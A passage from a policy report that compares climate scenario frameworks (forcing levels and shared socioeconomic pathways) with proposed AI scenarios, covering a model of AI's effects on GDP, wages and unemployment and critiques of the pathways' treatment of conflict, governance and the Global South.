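- the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, with each task weighted by what employers paid for it in 2024;
- diffusion, the share of occasions on which people actually use AI for those tasks;
- the productivity gain on each such occasion;
- the automation share, or how much of the work done with AI is done by AI outright, without a worker;
- the reinstatement ratio, which is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task automated.

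Two labour market frictions then affect how quickly displaced workers find jobs. The search discount reflects how much harder it is to find work outside one's own group of occupations. In normal times, a cognitive worker's search for other kinds of work is 17 per cent as effective as a search for cognitive work. Posting speed is the share of the staff shortage in growing occupations that employers advertise each month.

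| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI (the two multiplied) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
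| Posting speed, per month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The imaginary AI has a single level of ability, but it would land a little above the modest scenario if few people used it and a little below the extreme one if most did. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, AI does more of its work without a worker, fewer new human tasks appear, and switching occupations gets harder. All three changes hurt cognitive workers. Faster job posting helps them find jobs, and a larger gain per use tends to raise the average wage in the model.

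The share of work done with AI can be estimated today, but only roughly. Korinek and colleagues put it at 1.4 per cent for mid-2026, assuming that AI affects 14 per cent of tasks and that diffusion is 10 per cent. The 14 per cent comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's assistant. It is the share of working time spent on tasks where Claude sees significant use, with use that only assists a worker counted at half. The model therefore uses data on use to measure ability, so its starting point already mixes the two quantities it is meant to separate.

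The 10 per cent is a judgement. In late 2025, 18 per cent of US firms used AI, but only for some of their work, so the researchers set a lower figure. Korinek and colleagues describe the 14 per cent as conservative.

### From tasks to GDP

In the model, AI lowers the cost of a task whether it helps a worker or replaces one. To a first approximation, the economy's productivity rises by:

0.6 × share of tasks affected × diffusion × gain per use

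Here 0.6 is workers' share of national income, and the gain is a logarithm, as in the forcing formula. The substantial scenario gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2 per cent. With the same gain per use, the AI able to do half of cognitive tasks would add 1.7 per cent at 20 per cent diffusion and 6.7 per cent at 80 per cent.

The gain per use is the least settled number in the formula. Field trials and studies of leading firms suggest a log gain of 0.30 to 0.45, or an improvement of 35 to 57 per cent. An estimate from conversations with Claude is 1.6, which would mean people work five times as fast.

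GDP rises by more than productivity because automation moves work from people to machines, and the economy builds more machines to do it. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 per cent larger, which adds about 5 per cent to GDP on top of the productivity gain.

Demand for cognitive workers weakens. Each year their wages close only half of the gap to the level that would keep them all employed, so firms lay some of them off. The laid-off workers then look for jobs in occupations where the model's frictions slow their search.

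| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with a path without AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with a path without AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
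| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and say that none can be ruled out today. Their Anthropic Institute model takes AI's abilities as given, while *GATE* derives them from investment. AI in their model therefore cannot speed up its own development, except to the extent that a user assumes larger gains per use. Better research adds little by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, though the researchers say their estimate of this effect is probably a lower bound. They also leave out catastrophic risks and rapid advances in robotics.

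GDP has some appeal as a common scale because governments publish it, it is widely known, and it adds up the effects of AI on law firms and hospitals in one unit. But it comes at the end of the chain, so it responds late. By the formula above, today's 1.4 per cent of work would have raised productivity by only 0.25 to 0.4 per cent, too little to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations. Nearly all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. Measuring AI's effect on GDP also requires a comparison with a path without AI, which nobody can observe, and climate researchers know this baseline problem well.

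GDP is also a poor guide to how people fare. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how quickly cognitive wages adjust. With fully flexible wages, GDP ends up 36.6 per cent above the path without AI, but cognitive workers' wages are 42 per cent below that path and their unemployment rate is 2.6 per cent. With very rigid wages, GDP ends up 29.2 per cent above the path without AI and cognitive workers' wages are 3 per cent above it, but their unemployment rate is 24 per cent. A study of retraining or unemployment insurance that took only GDP from the scenario would miss the wage and unemployment figures, which matter most for it.

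The effect of AI on GDP is uncertain too. If the supply of capital responds weakly to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 per cent above the path without AI. If it responds without limit, the figure is 43 per cent. That spread is no worse than the differences in climate sensitivity between climate models, which researchers can handle because they agree on the forcing first and then compare how models respond to it. Labelling AI scenarios by GDP would be like labelling climate scenarios by warming, since models given the same assumptions about AI would produce different labels.

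### One number, several or none

The share of work done with AI is the best candidate for a single number that AI scenarios could have in common. It sits in the middle of the causal chain, and the Anthropic Institute model always multiplies ability by diffusion, so different mixtures of the two can have the same effect, as different mixtures of gases can produce the same forcing. Researchers could fix three levels for 2030, such as 4, 12 and 30 per cent, as climate researchers fixed four levels of forcing. Labour economists could start work on each level immediately, while others debated which combinations of investment, ability and adoption would lead there.

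However, scenarios with the same share of work can affect people very differently. Korinek and colleagues reran the substantial scenario, keeping the share of work at 12 per cent and the gain per use unchanged. They raised the automation share to 90 per cent, removed the new human tasks, made it harder for workers to switch occupations, and made capital slower to respond. GDP was still 7.2 per cent above the path without AI, close to the original 8.3. But total labour income went from 1.4 per cent above that path to about 7 per cent below it.

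The share of work AI does also doesn't capture the dangers that come from ability alone. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol partly to judge whether it could automate AI research, which a single company could do with its own models even if most other firms had not adopted AI. For a researcher studying that risk, it matters whether AI does 10 per cent of cognitive work because it can do half of it but few people use it, or because it can do a fifth and half of the possible users have adopted it. AI has much more unused ability in the first case.

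A small set of numbers would keep these differences visible. Korinek and colleagues hope to reduce disagreements about AI's economic effects to disagreements about a few measurable quantities. To try this with the public, they surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, asking among other things when AI would match professionals at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, and whether it would work alone.

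The median answer for the share of tasks affected was 44 per cent, between the substantial and extreme scenarios. The median for diffusion, 40 per cent, matched the substantial scenario, and the median automation share, 47 per cent, was close to the modest one. When the researchers ran each respondent's answers through the model, the median GDP gain was 8.6 per cent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. But judging by the separate medians, the typical respondent expects more capable AI than that scenario assumes, with more of it working alongside people.

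Seven inputs with three possible values each make 2,187 scenarios, which is too many to use. The three published scenarios cover little of that range. For example, none of them has highly capable AI that mostly assists workers. Keeping only ability, diffusion and the automation share, with a high and a low value for each, would leave eight combinations. Researchers would still need a better measure of ability than records of how people use one company's assistant, and the time horizon cannot yet serve as that measure.

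One argument against a common number is that tests go out of date quickly. METR's longest tasks stopped being long enough within a few years, and a scenario named after a score could still be in use after the test is obsolete. Words can also describe things that have no unit, such as public trust or who controls the most capable systems. Most AI scenarios already have names instead of numbers, such as "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off" in *AI 2030 Scenarios* from GO-Science, the UK government's science office. The newest climate scenarios also have names instead of numbers.

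But names alone are hard to check against events. Besides the 1-to-5 levels, Hobbs and colleagues' February 2026 paper gave each OECD scenario a set of rough time horizons. If progress stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 have a 50% chance of completing software tasks of about four hours, double the length at the time of writing. In June, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval that started at 5 hours. Time horizons are an unreliable measure, but they showed that the world had already moved past the stalled scenario. The OECD's levels could not have shown this, because they were last rated for systems of November 2024.

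## The shared socioeconomic pathways and how they combine with forcing levels

The same radiative forcing can be a nuisance in one country and a disaster in another, just as the same share of work done by AI can leave workers better or worse off depending on their society. Climate researchers therefore described societies separately from the climate, in five shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), and combined the two afterwards. *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) explains how the pathways work.

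### Five societies on two axes

The designers arranged the pathways along two axes, based on how hard it would be for each society to cut emissions (the challenge to mitigation) and to cope with a warmer climate (the challenge to adaptation). Four pathways occupy the corners, and SSP2 is in the middle.

| Pathway | Cutting emissions | Coping with warming | Storyline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Easier | Easier | Countries invest in health and schooling, inequality falls, and people use less energy and fewer materials. |
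| SSP2, Middle of the Road | Medium | Medium | Past trends roughly continue. Growth is uneven and progress on shared goals is slow. |
| SSP3, Regional Rivalry | Harder | Harder | Nationalism revives and governments put their own food and energy security first. Education suffers, growth is slow, and population rises fast in poorer countries. |
| SSP4, Inequality | Easier | Harder | A well-educated, globally connected group runs a high-tech economy, while poorer societies do low-tech manual work. |
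| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled Development | Harder | Easier | Markets, technology and good schools make the world rich quickly, and it burns a great deal of coal, oil and gas to get there. |

SSP4 and SSP5 are the reason for having two axes. In SSP5, the imaginary river town would have the money and engineers for a flood wall, even though emissions were rising rapidly. In SSP4, the energy industry could switch to low-carbon sources fairly easily, but most of the town's residents would be too poor to protect themselves.

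### From a storyline to numbers

Large teams of experts wrote the storylines. Groups of five to ten people then drew up tables describing, in words, what modellers should assume about matters such as fossil fuel supplies, new technology and lifestyles.

Population was quantified first. Demographers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, assigned each storyline levels of fertility, mortality, migration and education. KC, Dhakad and colleagues (2024) list these choices in *Updating SSPs' Population and Human Capital Projections*. In SSP3, countries with high fertility keep high birth and death rates, few people migrate, and schooling stays poor. In SSP5, birth rates are low in poorer countries but high in rich ones, and schooling improves quickly. The original projections for 2100 were 12.6 billion people under SSP3 and about 7 billion under SSP5.

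Education affects the numbers twice, because women with more schooling tend to have fewer children and because educated workers produce more. Three teams of economists used the population figures to project GDP. Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann (2024), in *GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, use this formula:

output = A × K^α × L₁^β₁ × L₂^β₂ × … × L₈^β₈

Here A is productivity and K is capital. L₁ to L₈ are the numbers of workers in eight groups, defined by two age bands and four levels of education. The researchers estimated the exponents from records of 171 countries between 1970 and 2019. If a group's exponent were 0.1, for example, 10 per cent more workers in that group would raise output by about 1 per cent. Productivity also depends on education and on how far a country is behind the technological frontier.

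The OECD team, whose GDP figures became the marker for all five pathways, focused on how countries catch up. *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs* (Dellink, Chateau and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which each country has its own frontier and grows faster the further behind that frontier it is. How fast it catches up also depends on how open its economy is, so a storyline in which countries turn inward slows growth in the poor countries with the most catching up to do. In the 2017 figures, average income per person in 2100 is almost $140,000 in SSP5 and about $20,000 in SSP3, in 2005 dollars.

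Two pathways can have the same figure for different reasons, which are given only in the storylines. In both SSP1 and SSP5, 92 per cent of people live in cities by 2100. In SSP1 compact cities are desirable because they use resources efficiently, while in SSP5 large engineering projects have made city housing attractive.

Finally, six IAM teams combined the population and GDP figures with the storylines to calculate energy use, land use and emissions. They produced 105 scenarios, with and without climate policy. Without new policy, annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 range from about 25 billion tonnes to more than 120 billion.

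Each pathway has one marker run and, as with the RCPs, each marker comes from a different model. To isolate the effect of the socioeconomic assumptions, a reader therefore has to compare several pathways run on a single model.

### Why the storylines leave out climate policy

According to O'Neill and colleagues, the designers left climate policy out so that the pathways could serve as baselines for studies of many different policies. If SSP2 already included a carbon tax that cut emissions by a third, a researcher who wanted to test a carbon tax would have to add a second tax to the first, and could not tell what the first had achieved. The designers left out climate damage for the same reason, so SSP3 includes no harvest losses from heat until a researcher adds warming to it.

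The storylines still include policies other than climate policy. SSP1 includes heavy spending on schools and health, and SSP3 includes weak air pollution laws. Descriptions of climate policy in the baselines differ slightly. Riahi and colleagues describe the baselines as free of new climate policies "beyond those in place today", while O'Neill and colleagues call them no-policy scenarios. O'Neill and colleagues also report that people outside research often find these scenarios unrealistic, which makes them harder to use in workshops and policy discussions.

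### One row of the matrix

Researchers combine the pathways with forcing levels in a grid, with the five SSPs as rows and the forcing levels as columns, so each cell pairs a society with a climate. Each society reaches one forcing level without new climate policy, and modellers have to add policy to reach a lower one.

If each modelling team invented its own policies, their results would differ for reasons unrelated to the pathways' assumptions about society. The designers therefore wrote shared policy assumptions, which describe how soon countries cooperate on emissions in each pathway and how well their policies cover farms and forests. In SSP1 and SSP4, all countries cooperate from 2020. In SSP2 and SSP5, they start to cooperate at different times between 2020 and 2040. In SSP3, richer countries join between 2020 and 2040, poorer ones join between 2030 and 2050, and policy barely covers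 farms and forests. The modelling teams chose the policy instruments themselves.

The row for SSP2 looks like this:

| Forcing in 2100 (watts per square metre) | What the models found for SSP2 |
|---|---|
| 8.5 | Not reached |
| 6.5 to 7.3 | The baseline, where the society ends up without new climate policy. Carbon dioxide emissions double over the century. |
| 6.0 and 4.5 | Reached with climate policy |
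| 3.4 | Reached if low-carbon sources supply about half of the world's energy in 2050, compared with 17 per cent in 2010 |
| 2.6 | Reached if they supply about 60 per cent. The average carbon price is about $10 a tonne in the marker run and up to $110 in other models. |

The figure of ten dollars a tonne is an average of prices from 2010 to 2100, with future prices discounted by 5 per cent a year, so later prices can be much higher. At that rate, a price of $100 in 2050 counts as only $14.

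For the same 2.6 target, the marker price ranges from about $9 in SSP1 to $25 in SSP5, nearly a threefold difference. Within SSP2 alone, prices differ by a factor of eleven across models. Comparisons of the cost of climate policy across societies therefore have to allow for differences between models, which can be larger than the differences between societies.

### Cells that the models could not fill

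In every model that ran the pathways, only SSP5 reached a forcing as high as RCP8.5 without climate policy. The marker scenarios for SSP1, SSP2 and SSP3 ended at about 5, 6.5 and 7.2 watts per square metre. Riahi and colleagues conclude that 8.5 watts can arise only under a fairly narrow range of circumstances.

This was awkward for impact researchers. SSP5 is a rich society that copes well with warming, so the set had no consistent scenario in which the hottest climate hits a badly prepared society. Riahi and colleagues suggested a version of SSP3 with faster growth to fill the gap. Hausfather reports that the modelling teams for the 2026 scenarios found similar emissions for SSP3 and SSP5 at the top of the new, lower range, and chose SSP3 for the "High" scenario because its fragmented world is more relevant to studying severe risks.

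At the other end of the grid, no model could get SSP3 down to 2.6 watts, and one model, WITCH, could not get SSP5 there either. A model can fail because it has no options left for cutting emissions, because it limits how fast new technology can spread, or because the carbon price gets too high for its equations to be solved. Riahi and colleagues read the failures as a sign of higher risk and stress that failure in a model does not prove the target impossible in the real world. Conversely, politics could block a path that is easy in a model.

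The SSP3 cell is empty partly because of the policies the designers assumed. They chose each pathway's policy assumptions mainly to reinforce its position on the mitigation axis, so SSP3 combines a society in which mitigation is difficult with weak, late climate policy. Running SSP3 with SSP1's policies would help show how much of the difficulty comes from the society itself.

Failed runs also distort the cells that do have numbers. Four teams ran SSP5, but the carbon prices for its 2.6 cell come only from the three models that found a solution. The range therefore leaves out the model in which the target was hardest to reach.

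### What users did with the framework

By 2020, more than 780 papers had used the GDP figures and more than 580 had used the storylines, but only about 60 had used the education figures. Researchers also extended the pathways to subjects such as health, oceans and violent conflict, and to particular regions and countries. One project wrote versions for Europe and then, with local participants, for Scotland, Hungary and the Iberian peninsula.

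O'Neill and colleagues found no agreed method for producing local versions of the pathways. Some teams wrote local stories first and matched them to a global pathway later, while others used the pathways to test existing plans. This flexibility attracted users but made the local versions hard to compare, because two regional studies labelled "SSP3" could assume quite different things.

Researchers in other fields found the pathways less useful. Biodiversity experts found little in them about how people relate to nature, and began their own framework. A project on the United Nations' development goals started from SSP1 but found no scenario that met all the goals. Shared policy assumptions never became common in adaptation research, because measures such as dykes and early warnings depend heavily on local conditions.

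### The 2024 update

The original population and GDP projections started from 2010, so they did not account for the COVID-19 pandemic or the war in Ukraine. At the release of the new figures in February 2024, IAMC (2024), the consortium of IAM teams, listed four possible levels of revision, from changing the starting year to replacing the whole framework. The update was at the second level, with new projections and models but the same storylines.

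The population figures for SSP2 had risen with each revision, as IIASA reports:

| Round of projections | Peak year | Population at peak (billions) | Population in 2100 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2070 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| 2018 | 2070 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| 2023, released in 2024 | 2080 | 10.13 | 9.88 |

The main reasons were lower death rates and a slower expected fall in birth rates in high-fertility countries.

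According to Hausfather, total GDP in SSP2 barely changed but the population is 11 per cent larger, so income per person in 2100 is about 10 per cent lower than in the old version. It is 10 to 25 per cent lower in most of the pathways, but mostly unchanged in SSP3 and SSP4, the two worlds where adaptation is hardest. Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann, whose projections are separate from the OECD's, found lower average income in all five pathways. They attribute this to less education, smaller productivity gains and slower catch-up by poorer countries.

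Such revisions affect results in climate economics. *SSP economic growth projections*, an update by another team, put old and new income figures for SSP2 into DICE, a simple IAM. With the new figures, the estimated social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, was almost 30 per cent higher for both 2015 and 2030.

The current release, IIASA's *Basic Drivers* (2025), uses new data but omits Afghanistan, Palestine, Syria and Venezuela from its main tables because recent turmoil has made their GDP projections too unreliable for country studies.

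The update also made the distinction between a scenario and a forecast less clear. KC and colleagues write that a projection is not a forecast and cannot be wrong, but they also try to make the middle scenario, SSP2, a forecast. IIASA calls SSP2 the most likely scenario from today's perspective. Four of the seven CMIP7 scenarios use SSP2, and none uses SSP4.

### An illustrative matrix for AI

The same design would let AI researchers separate how capable AI becomes from what kind of society receives it. In the illustration below, the columns show the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do in 2035, and the rows describe three societies. Each cell gives the share of cognitive work that AI does, which is ability multiplied by diffusion. All the figures are invented.

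| Society | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do 50% | AI can do 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prepared:** people use AI on 60% of possible occasions, and displaced workers get income support and retraining | 12% | 30% | 48% |
| **Cautious:** people use AI on 20% of possible occasions, and professions change slowly | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| **Divided:** people use AI on 60% of possible occasions, a few firms own the best systems, and displaced workers get little help | 12% | 30% | 48% |

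The first and third rows contain identical numbers, but a worker would much prefer to live under the conditions in the first. A labour economist could compare the two rows within one column to see the effect of income support and retraining at a given level of AI. A researcher studying whether a company could automate its own AI research might need only the columns.

Some cells might have no solution, as with SSP3 at 2.6 watts. One might be a cautious society with highly capable AI. In Epoch AI's *GATE* model, new chips are paid for out of economic output, so a world that rarely used AI might never pay for systems that could do 80 per cent of cognitive tasks, though a single cautious country could still import them.

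The five SSPs would make poor rows for this table. O'Neill and colleagues list unexpectedly rapid progress in AI among the futures that the set may under-represent. The SSPs differ mainly in slow-moving quantities such as population and schooling, which have little time to diverge by 2035. AI could also change a society within the period its row describes, so the "prepared" society might need a different storyline in the last column than in the first.

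AI researchers would also have to decide what counts as AI policy and keep it out of the rows. A law that requires a doctor to sign every prescription slows the use of AI in medicine, even if legislators passed it decades before AI could prescribe anything. If the "cautious" row already includes that law, researchers can't use the row as a baseline for measuring the law's effect.

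## What the socioeconomic pathways leave out: politics, conflict and the Global South

The storylines of the shared socioeconomic pathways are full of politics, from the nationalism of SSP3 to the divided societies of SSP4. But none of the numbers published with them in 2017 measured how well a country is governed or whether it is at war. The income figures that impact researchers download for SSP3 therefore leave out the economic damage of war, even though its storyline describes bitter rivalry.

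### Growth without wars

The three teams that projected GDP each covered all five pathways, producing fifteen sets of projections. Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, compared these projections with the past. In all three teams' models, poor countries with improving schools tend to catch up with rich ones, because an extra machine adds more to output where machines are scarce and copying a technology costs less than inventing it.

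In fourteen of the fifteen sets, the poorest countries grow much faster than the richest. There is little historical support for this. Buhaug and Vestby, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, ranked countries by their 1970 income and found that the poor ones had since grown about as fast on average as the rich ones, though growth varied much more among the poor ones.

Twelve countries, among them Burundi, Mali and Zimbabwe, had a GDP of less than $1,000 a head in 2013. They had grown by an average of 0.1 per cent a year since 1970. In the OECD team's version of SSP3, which is meant to be one of the two bleakest pathways, they grow by 3.2 per cent a year until 2100. Over 86 years, the old rate would make them 9 per cent richer, while the projected rate would make them fifteen times as rich.

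That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because choosing countries that were poor in 2013 selects those that had failed to grow and leaves out those that were just as poor in 1970 but later prospered. Ranking countries by their 1970 income avoids this flaw and still shows little catching up.

Poor countries also have more years in which their economies shrink, whether because of war, falling commodity prices, bad fiscal policy or political instability. The growth models contain no such shocks. Petrova and Hegre (2024), in a note on an IIASA website, illustrate the result with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It was richer than Bangladesh in 1970 and much poorer by 2016, after decades of corruption and civil war, yet in the OECD team's projections it reaches France's level of wealth by 2100.

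Only IIASA's version of SSP3, which freezes school enrolment rates at their 2010 levels, shows no convergence. Buhaug and Vestby consider it the closest of all fifteen projections to historical trends. If they are right, even the most pessimistic projection is roughly a continuation of the past.

According to Buhaug and Vestby, the OECD modellers had already acknowledged in 2017 that war, dependence on natural resources and poor governance appear in the storylines but have no effect on their GDP figures. No single pathway, such as SSP1, has to contain a typical amount of war, because a scenario is not a forecast. That argument is weaker for the pathways as a group, which are meant to span the plausible futures, because nearly every set of figures assumes that economic collapses become rare everywhere.

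Studies of mitigation can mostly ignore the assumption, because the poorest countries emit so little that their growth barely changes global emissions. It matters more for studies of drought or flooding. If the projected growth in Niger never happens, people hit by a drought there in 2080 will have far less money than those studies assumed, and the studies will have underestimated the harm.

Correcting the growth figures is difficult because poverty makes war more likely and war makes countries poorer. *Forecasting civil conflict along the shared socioeconomic pathways* (Hegre, Buhaug and colleagues, 2016) used records for 1960 to 2013 to estimate how social and economic conditions affect the risk of civil conflict, then forecast conflict to 2100 along each pathway. Risk fell most in the pathways with heavy investment in broad social development, especially for the least developed countries.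 But the forecast took the growth figures as given, so it left out the effect of war on growth. In a later note, Buhaug and Vestby list it among the studies that may be too optimistic.

In *The 'conflict trap' reduces economic growth in the shared socioeconomic pathways*, Petrova, Olafsdottir and colleagues (2023) simulated how conflict slows growth and how slow growth makes conflict more likely. Including both effects lowered expected income by an average of 25 per cent across countries, with the largest reductions in SSP3 and SSP4. Petrova and Hegre estimated losses of 50 to 70 per cent by the end of the century for Afghanistan, Niger, Yemen and the Philippines.

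Separate estimates from UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, help explain why the losses are so large. A country in conflict has an 80 per cent chance of still being in conflict the next year, which implies that conflicts last about five years on average. Each year of conflict lowers growth in income per head by 3 percentage points, so five years leave people about 14 per cent poorer than they would otherwise have been. About half of the countries that emerge from conflict return to it within eight years.

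Researchers can now download the conflict-adjusted incomes from the IIASA site. But the 2024 update to the main projections left income mostly unchanged in SSP3 and SSP4, the two pathways where Petrova and colleagues find the largest corrections. The main tables also now omit Afghanistan and Syria, two of the countries where politics matters most.

### Putting a number on government

Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues tried to add governance to the pathways in *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity*. They measured it with the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine the perceptions of citizens, businesses and experts on matters such as corruption, political stability and the rule of law. Using data on 173 countries from 1995 to 2015, they found that GDP per head, the share of people with higher education, and the gap in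 schooling between men and women predict a country's score well. The pathways already had projections for all three, so the team could calculate governance scores up to 2100.

In these projections, governance counts as weak when a country scores below the 2015 median. In SSP3, about 3 billion people, or 30 per cent of the world's population, still live under weak governance in 2050, and the number reaches 5 billion by 2100. In SSP2 it is about 1.5 billion people in some 40 countries in 2050, and in SSP1 weak governance has almost disappeared by that year. The choice of pathway makes little difference to Germany or Japan, which score highly in all of them, but governance in countries like Nigeria and Somalia could do anything from stagnate to improve threefold.

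Errors in the income projections carry over into these governance scores. If a projection wrongly makes the Democratic Republic of the Congo as rich as France, the formula will also overstate how well it is governed. Because the scores are calculated from quantities that change slowly, such as schooling, they also cannot show a government collapsing within a year, as can happen after a coup. Andrijevic (2023) concedes that the SSPs were never designed to capture rapid political breakdown and that the governance projections could therefore be too optimistic.

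Even so, the scores filled a gap. The designers had arranged the pathways by how hard each society would find it to adapt, but the framework had no measure of that difficulty. *Towards scenario representation of adaptive capacity* (2023), co-written by Keywan Riahi, the lead author of the main SSP paper, continues this work by proposing ways to measure a society's ability to adapt.

### Who builds the models, and what they minimise

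The societies most exposed to climate change have had little part in writing the scenarios. Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* (*PLOS Climate*) that IAM groups are mostly in Europe, North America and Japan. Few social scientists take part, and even fewer people from marginalised communities. Fourteen of the paper's 23 authors have an IIASA affiliation, and the paper acknowledges that working at well-resourced institutions, mostly in the Global North, shapes its authors' blind spots.

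Modelling choices that look technical can decide who bears the cost of climate policy. Conventional integrated assessment models calculate the cheapest way for the world as a whole to meet a climate target. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $20 in a poor country and $60 in a rich one. Such a model places the cuts in the poor country first. Rich countries could pay for them, but unless the scenario includes those payments, the poor country bears the cost in the model's results.

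Critics object that the mitigation scenarios in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report leave low-emitting countries too little room to develop and handle existing inequalities poorly. Pachauri and colleagues accept much of this but attribute a good part of the problem to the scenario framework. They argue that models can include fairness constraints if the scenario prescribes them. The SSP framework specifies when groups of countries start to cooperate but not how they should share the effort, so models default to the lowest-cost option. Their proposed remedies include writing effort sharing and international finance into scenarios and protecting a decent standard of living for everyone.

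Discount rates, which make future costs count for less, raise a similar question of fairness between generations. A model with a high rate tends to delay emission cuts and rely on later generations to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

Pereira, Gibson and colleagues make a more radical criticism in *Solving science conundrums in the climate-nature-equity polycrisis with integrated transformative scenarios* (*One Earth*, May 2026). They mapped 197 models that researchers use to study the future of societies and the environment. About half were IAMs, climate models or models of whole economies. Only four were agent-based models, which simulate how the interactions of many different individuals or firms produce an overall outcome.

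Pereira and colleagues argue that the dominant scenarios explore change only within existing institutions. A scenario can remove fossil fuels from the energy system, for example, while keeping an economy whose institutions developed around them. They want scenarios that describe transformed societies, written together with marginalised groups and holders of Indigenous knowledge. Some of the researchers behind the dominant scenarios share this view. Pereira's co-authors include Riahi, Detlef van Vuuren (who led the paper on the newest climate scenarios) and Nebojsa Nakicenovic (who edited the SRES report).

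Both papers offer research agendas, and neither contains a new scenario set. The critics disagree about how the pathways should treat convergence between rich and poor countries. Buhaug and Vestby find it implausible that poor countries will catch up so fast, while Pachauri and colleagues report calls for the pathways to represent convergence more strongly. The first is a claim about what is likely and the second about what is fair, so both could be right, but no single pathway can satisfy both. A new set would need one pathway in which governments act to close the gap and another in which it stays open.

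### The economists' objection

The dispute over convergence, the assumption that income gaps between countries narrow, is older than the SSPs. In the early 2000s, two statisticians criticised the IPCC for comparing countries' incomes at market exchange rates, according to *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022). These rates make poor countries look poorer than they are, because rent and haircuts cost less there. A model that closes this exaggerated gap will therefore project too much growth for those countries. The paper is sharply critical of the IPCC but treats this complaint as overstated. It also accuses the scenario builders of ridiculing their critics instead of engaging with them, and of keeping the convergence assumption long after economists had abandoned it.

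Welch (2024), in *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*, rejects all five pathways. The paper is a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, without peer review. Welch objects that the storylines bundle together forces such as nationalism, inequality and technology without evidence that they belong together, and without distinguishing causes from effects. His alternative drops the storylines and uses an identity:

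emissions = population × income per person × emissions per dollar of income

He took population from existing expert forecasts and projected the other two from their behaviour over recent decades, as a steady trend with random yearly shocks. The results give a range for 2100, which can be compared with his summary of the pathways:

| Pathway | World population in 2100 (billions) | Income per person in 2100 |
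|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | 7 | $13,000 (probably a misprint) |
| SSP2 | 9 | $60,000 |
| SSP3 | 13 | $21,000 |
| SSP4 | 9 | $38,000 |
| SSP5 | 7 | $139,000 |
| Welch's plausible range | 8 to 12.7 | $52,000 to $107,000 |

The figure for SSP1 would make that world poorer than SSP3, although its storyline describes it as prosperous and well educated. Of the other pathways, only SSP2 is inside both ranges, but it fails on emissions because Welch pairs it with a forcing of 4.5 watts per square metre, which is lower than he thinks likely without intervention.

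But SSP2 reaches 4.5 watts only with climate policy. Without new policy, its marker scenario matches Welch's central estimate of about 6.5 watts, and the markers for SSP1 and SSP3 end within or just above his plausible range of 4.5 to 7.0. Except for SSP5, the two approaches differ much less on how much forcing to expect than on what kind of society would produce it.

Welch also complains that mainstream economists had almost no part in designing the pathways. He cites a count of 15 economists among the Sixth Assessment Report's authors, none of whom had published in a top-five economics journal. He adds that prominent climate economists told him informally that they had felt unwelcome, though this is hearsay. Economists did produce the GDP projections, and Welch calls the work competent. Hsiang and Kopp, two researchers he quotes, make a more useful point. They wanted more specialists in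 development and political economy, who would have been the most likely to ask what happens to growth in a civil war.

A flood researcher in Mali needs figures for Mali, which world averages like Welch's don't provide. By Welch's test, SSP3 is too poor overall, while Buhaug and Vestby show that its poorest countries grow too fast. Both can be true if SSP3 projects too little growth for rich and middle-income countries and too much for the poorest ones.

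### Artificial intelligence inside the climate pathways

All these projections assume that past relationships between schooling, income and technology will hold until 2100. Carlsen and colleagues (2024) argue in a commentary for *One Earth* that AI could disrupt every driver in the SSPs and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) summarizes the commentary as a call to integrate emerging technologies, especially AI, into the pathways.

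The income projections rely heavily on schooling, and AI could change how much schooling raises incomes. In the extreme scenario of the Anthropic Institute's model, AI lowers the wages of American cognitive workers and raises those of other workers. If something similar happened worldwide, decades of investment in secondary schools and universities might raise incomes far less than the formulas imply. AI could also help poor countries catch up faster, for example by giving rural clinics access to medical knowledge that would otherwise take a generation to build up. The 2024 update left the storylines unchanged, and they include neither possibility.

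### Politics and geography in AI scenarios

AI scenario sets have gaps of their own. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, included politics in its set, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the start. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine, each of which either happens or doesn't, giving 512 combinations. They discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into a handful of typical futures.

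Three of the nine factors concern international politics:

- the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one;
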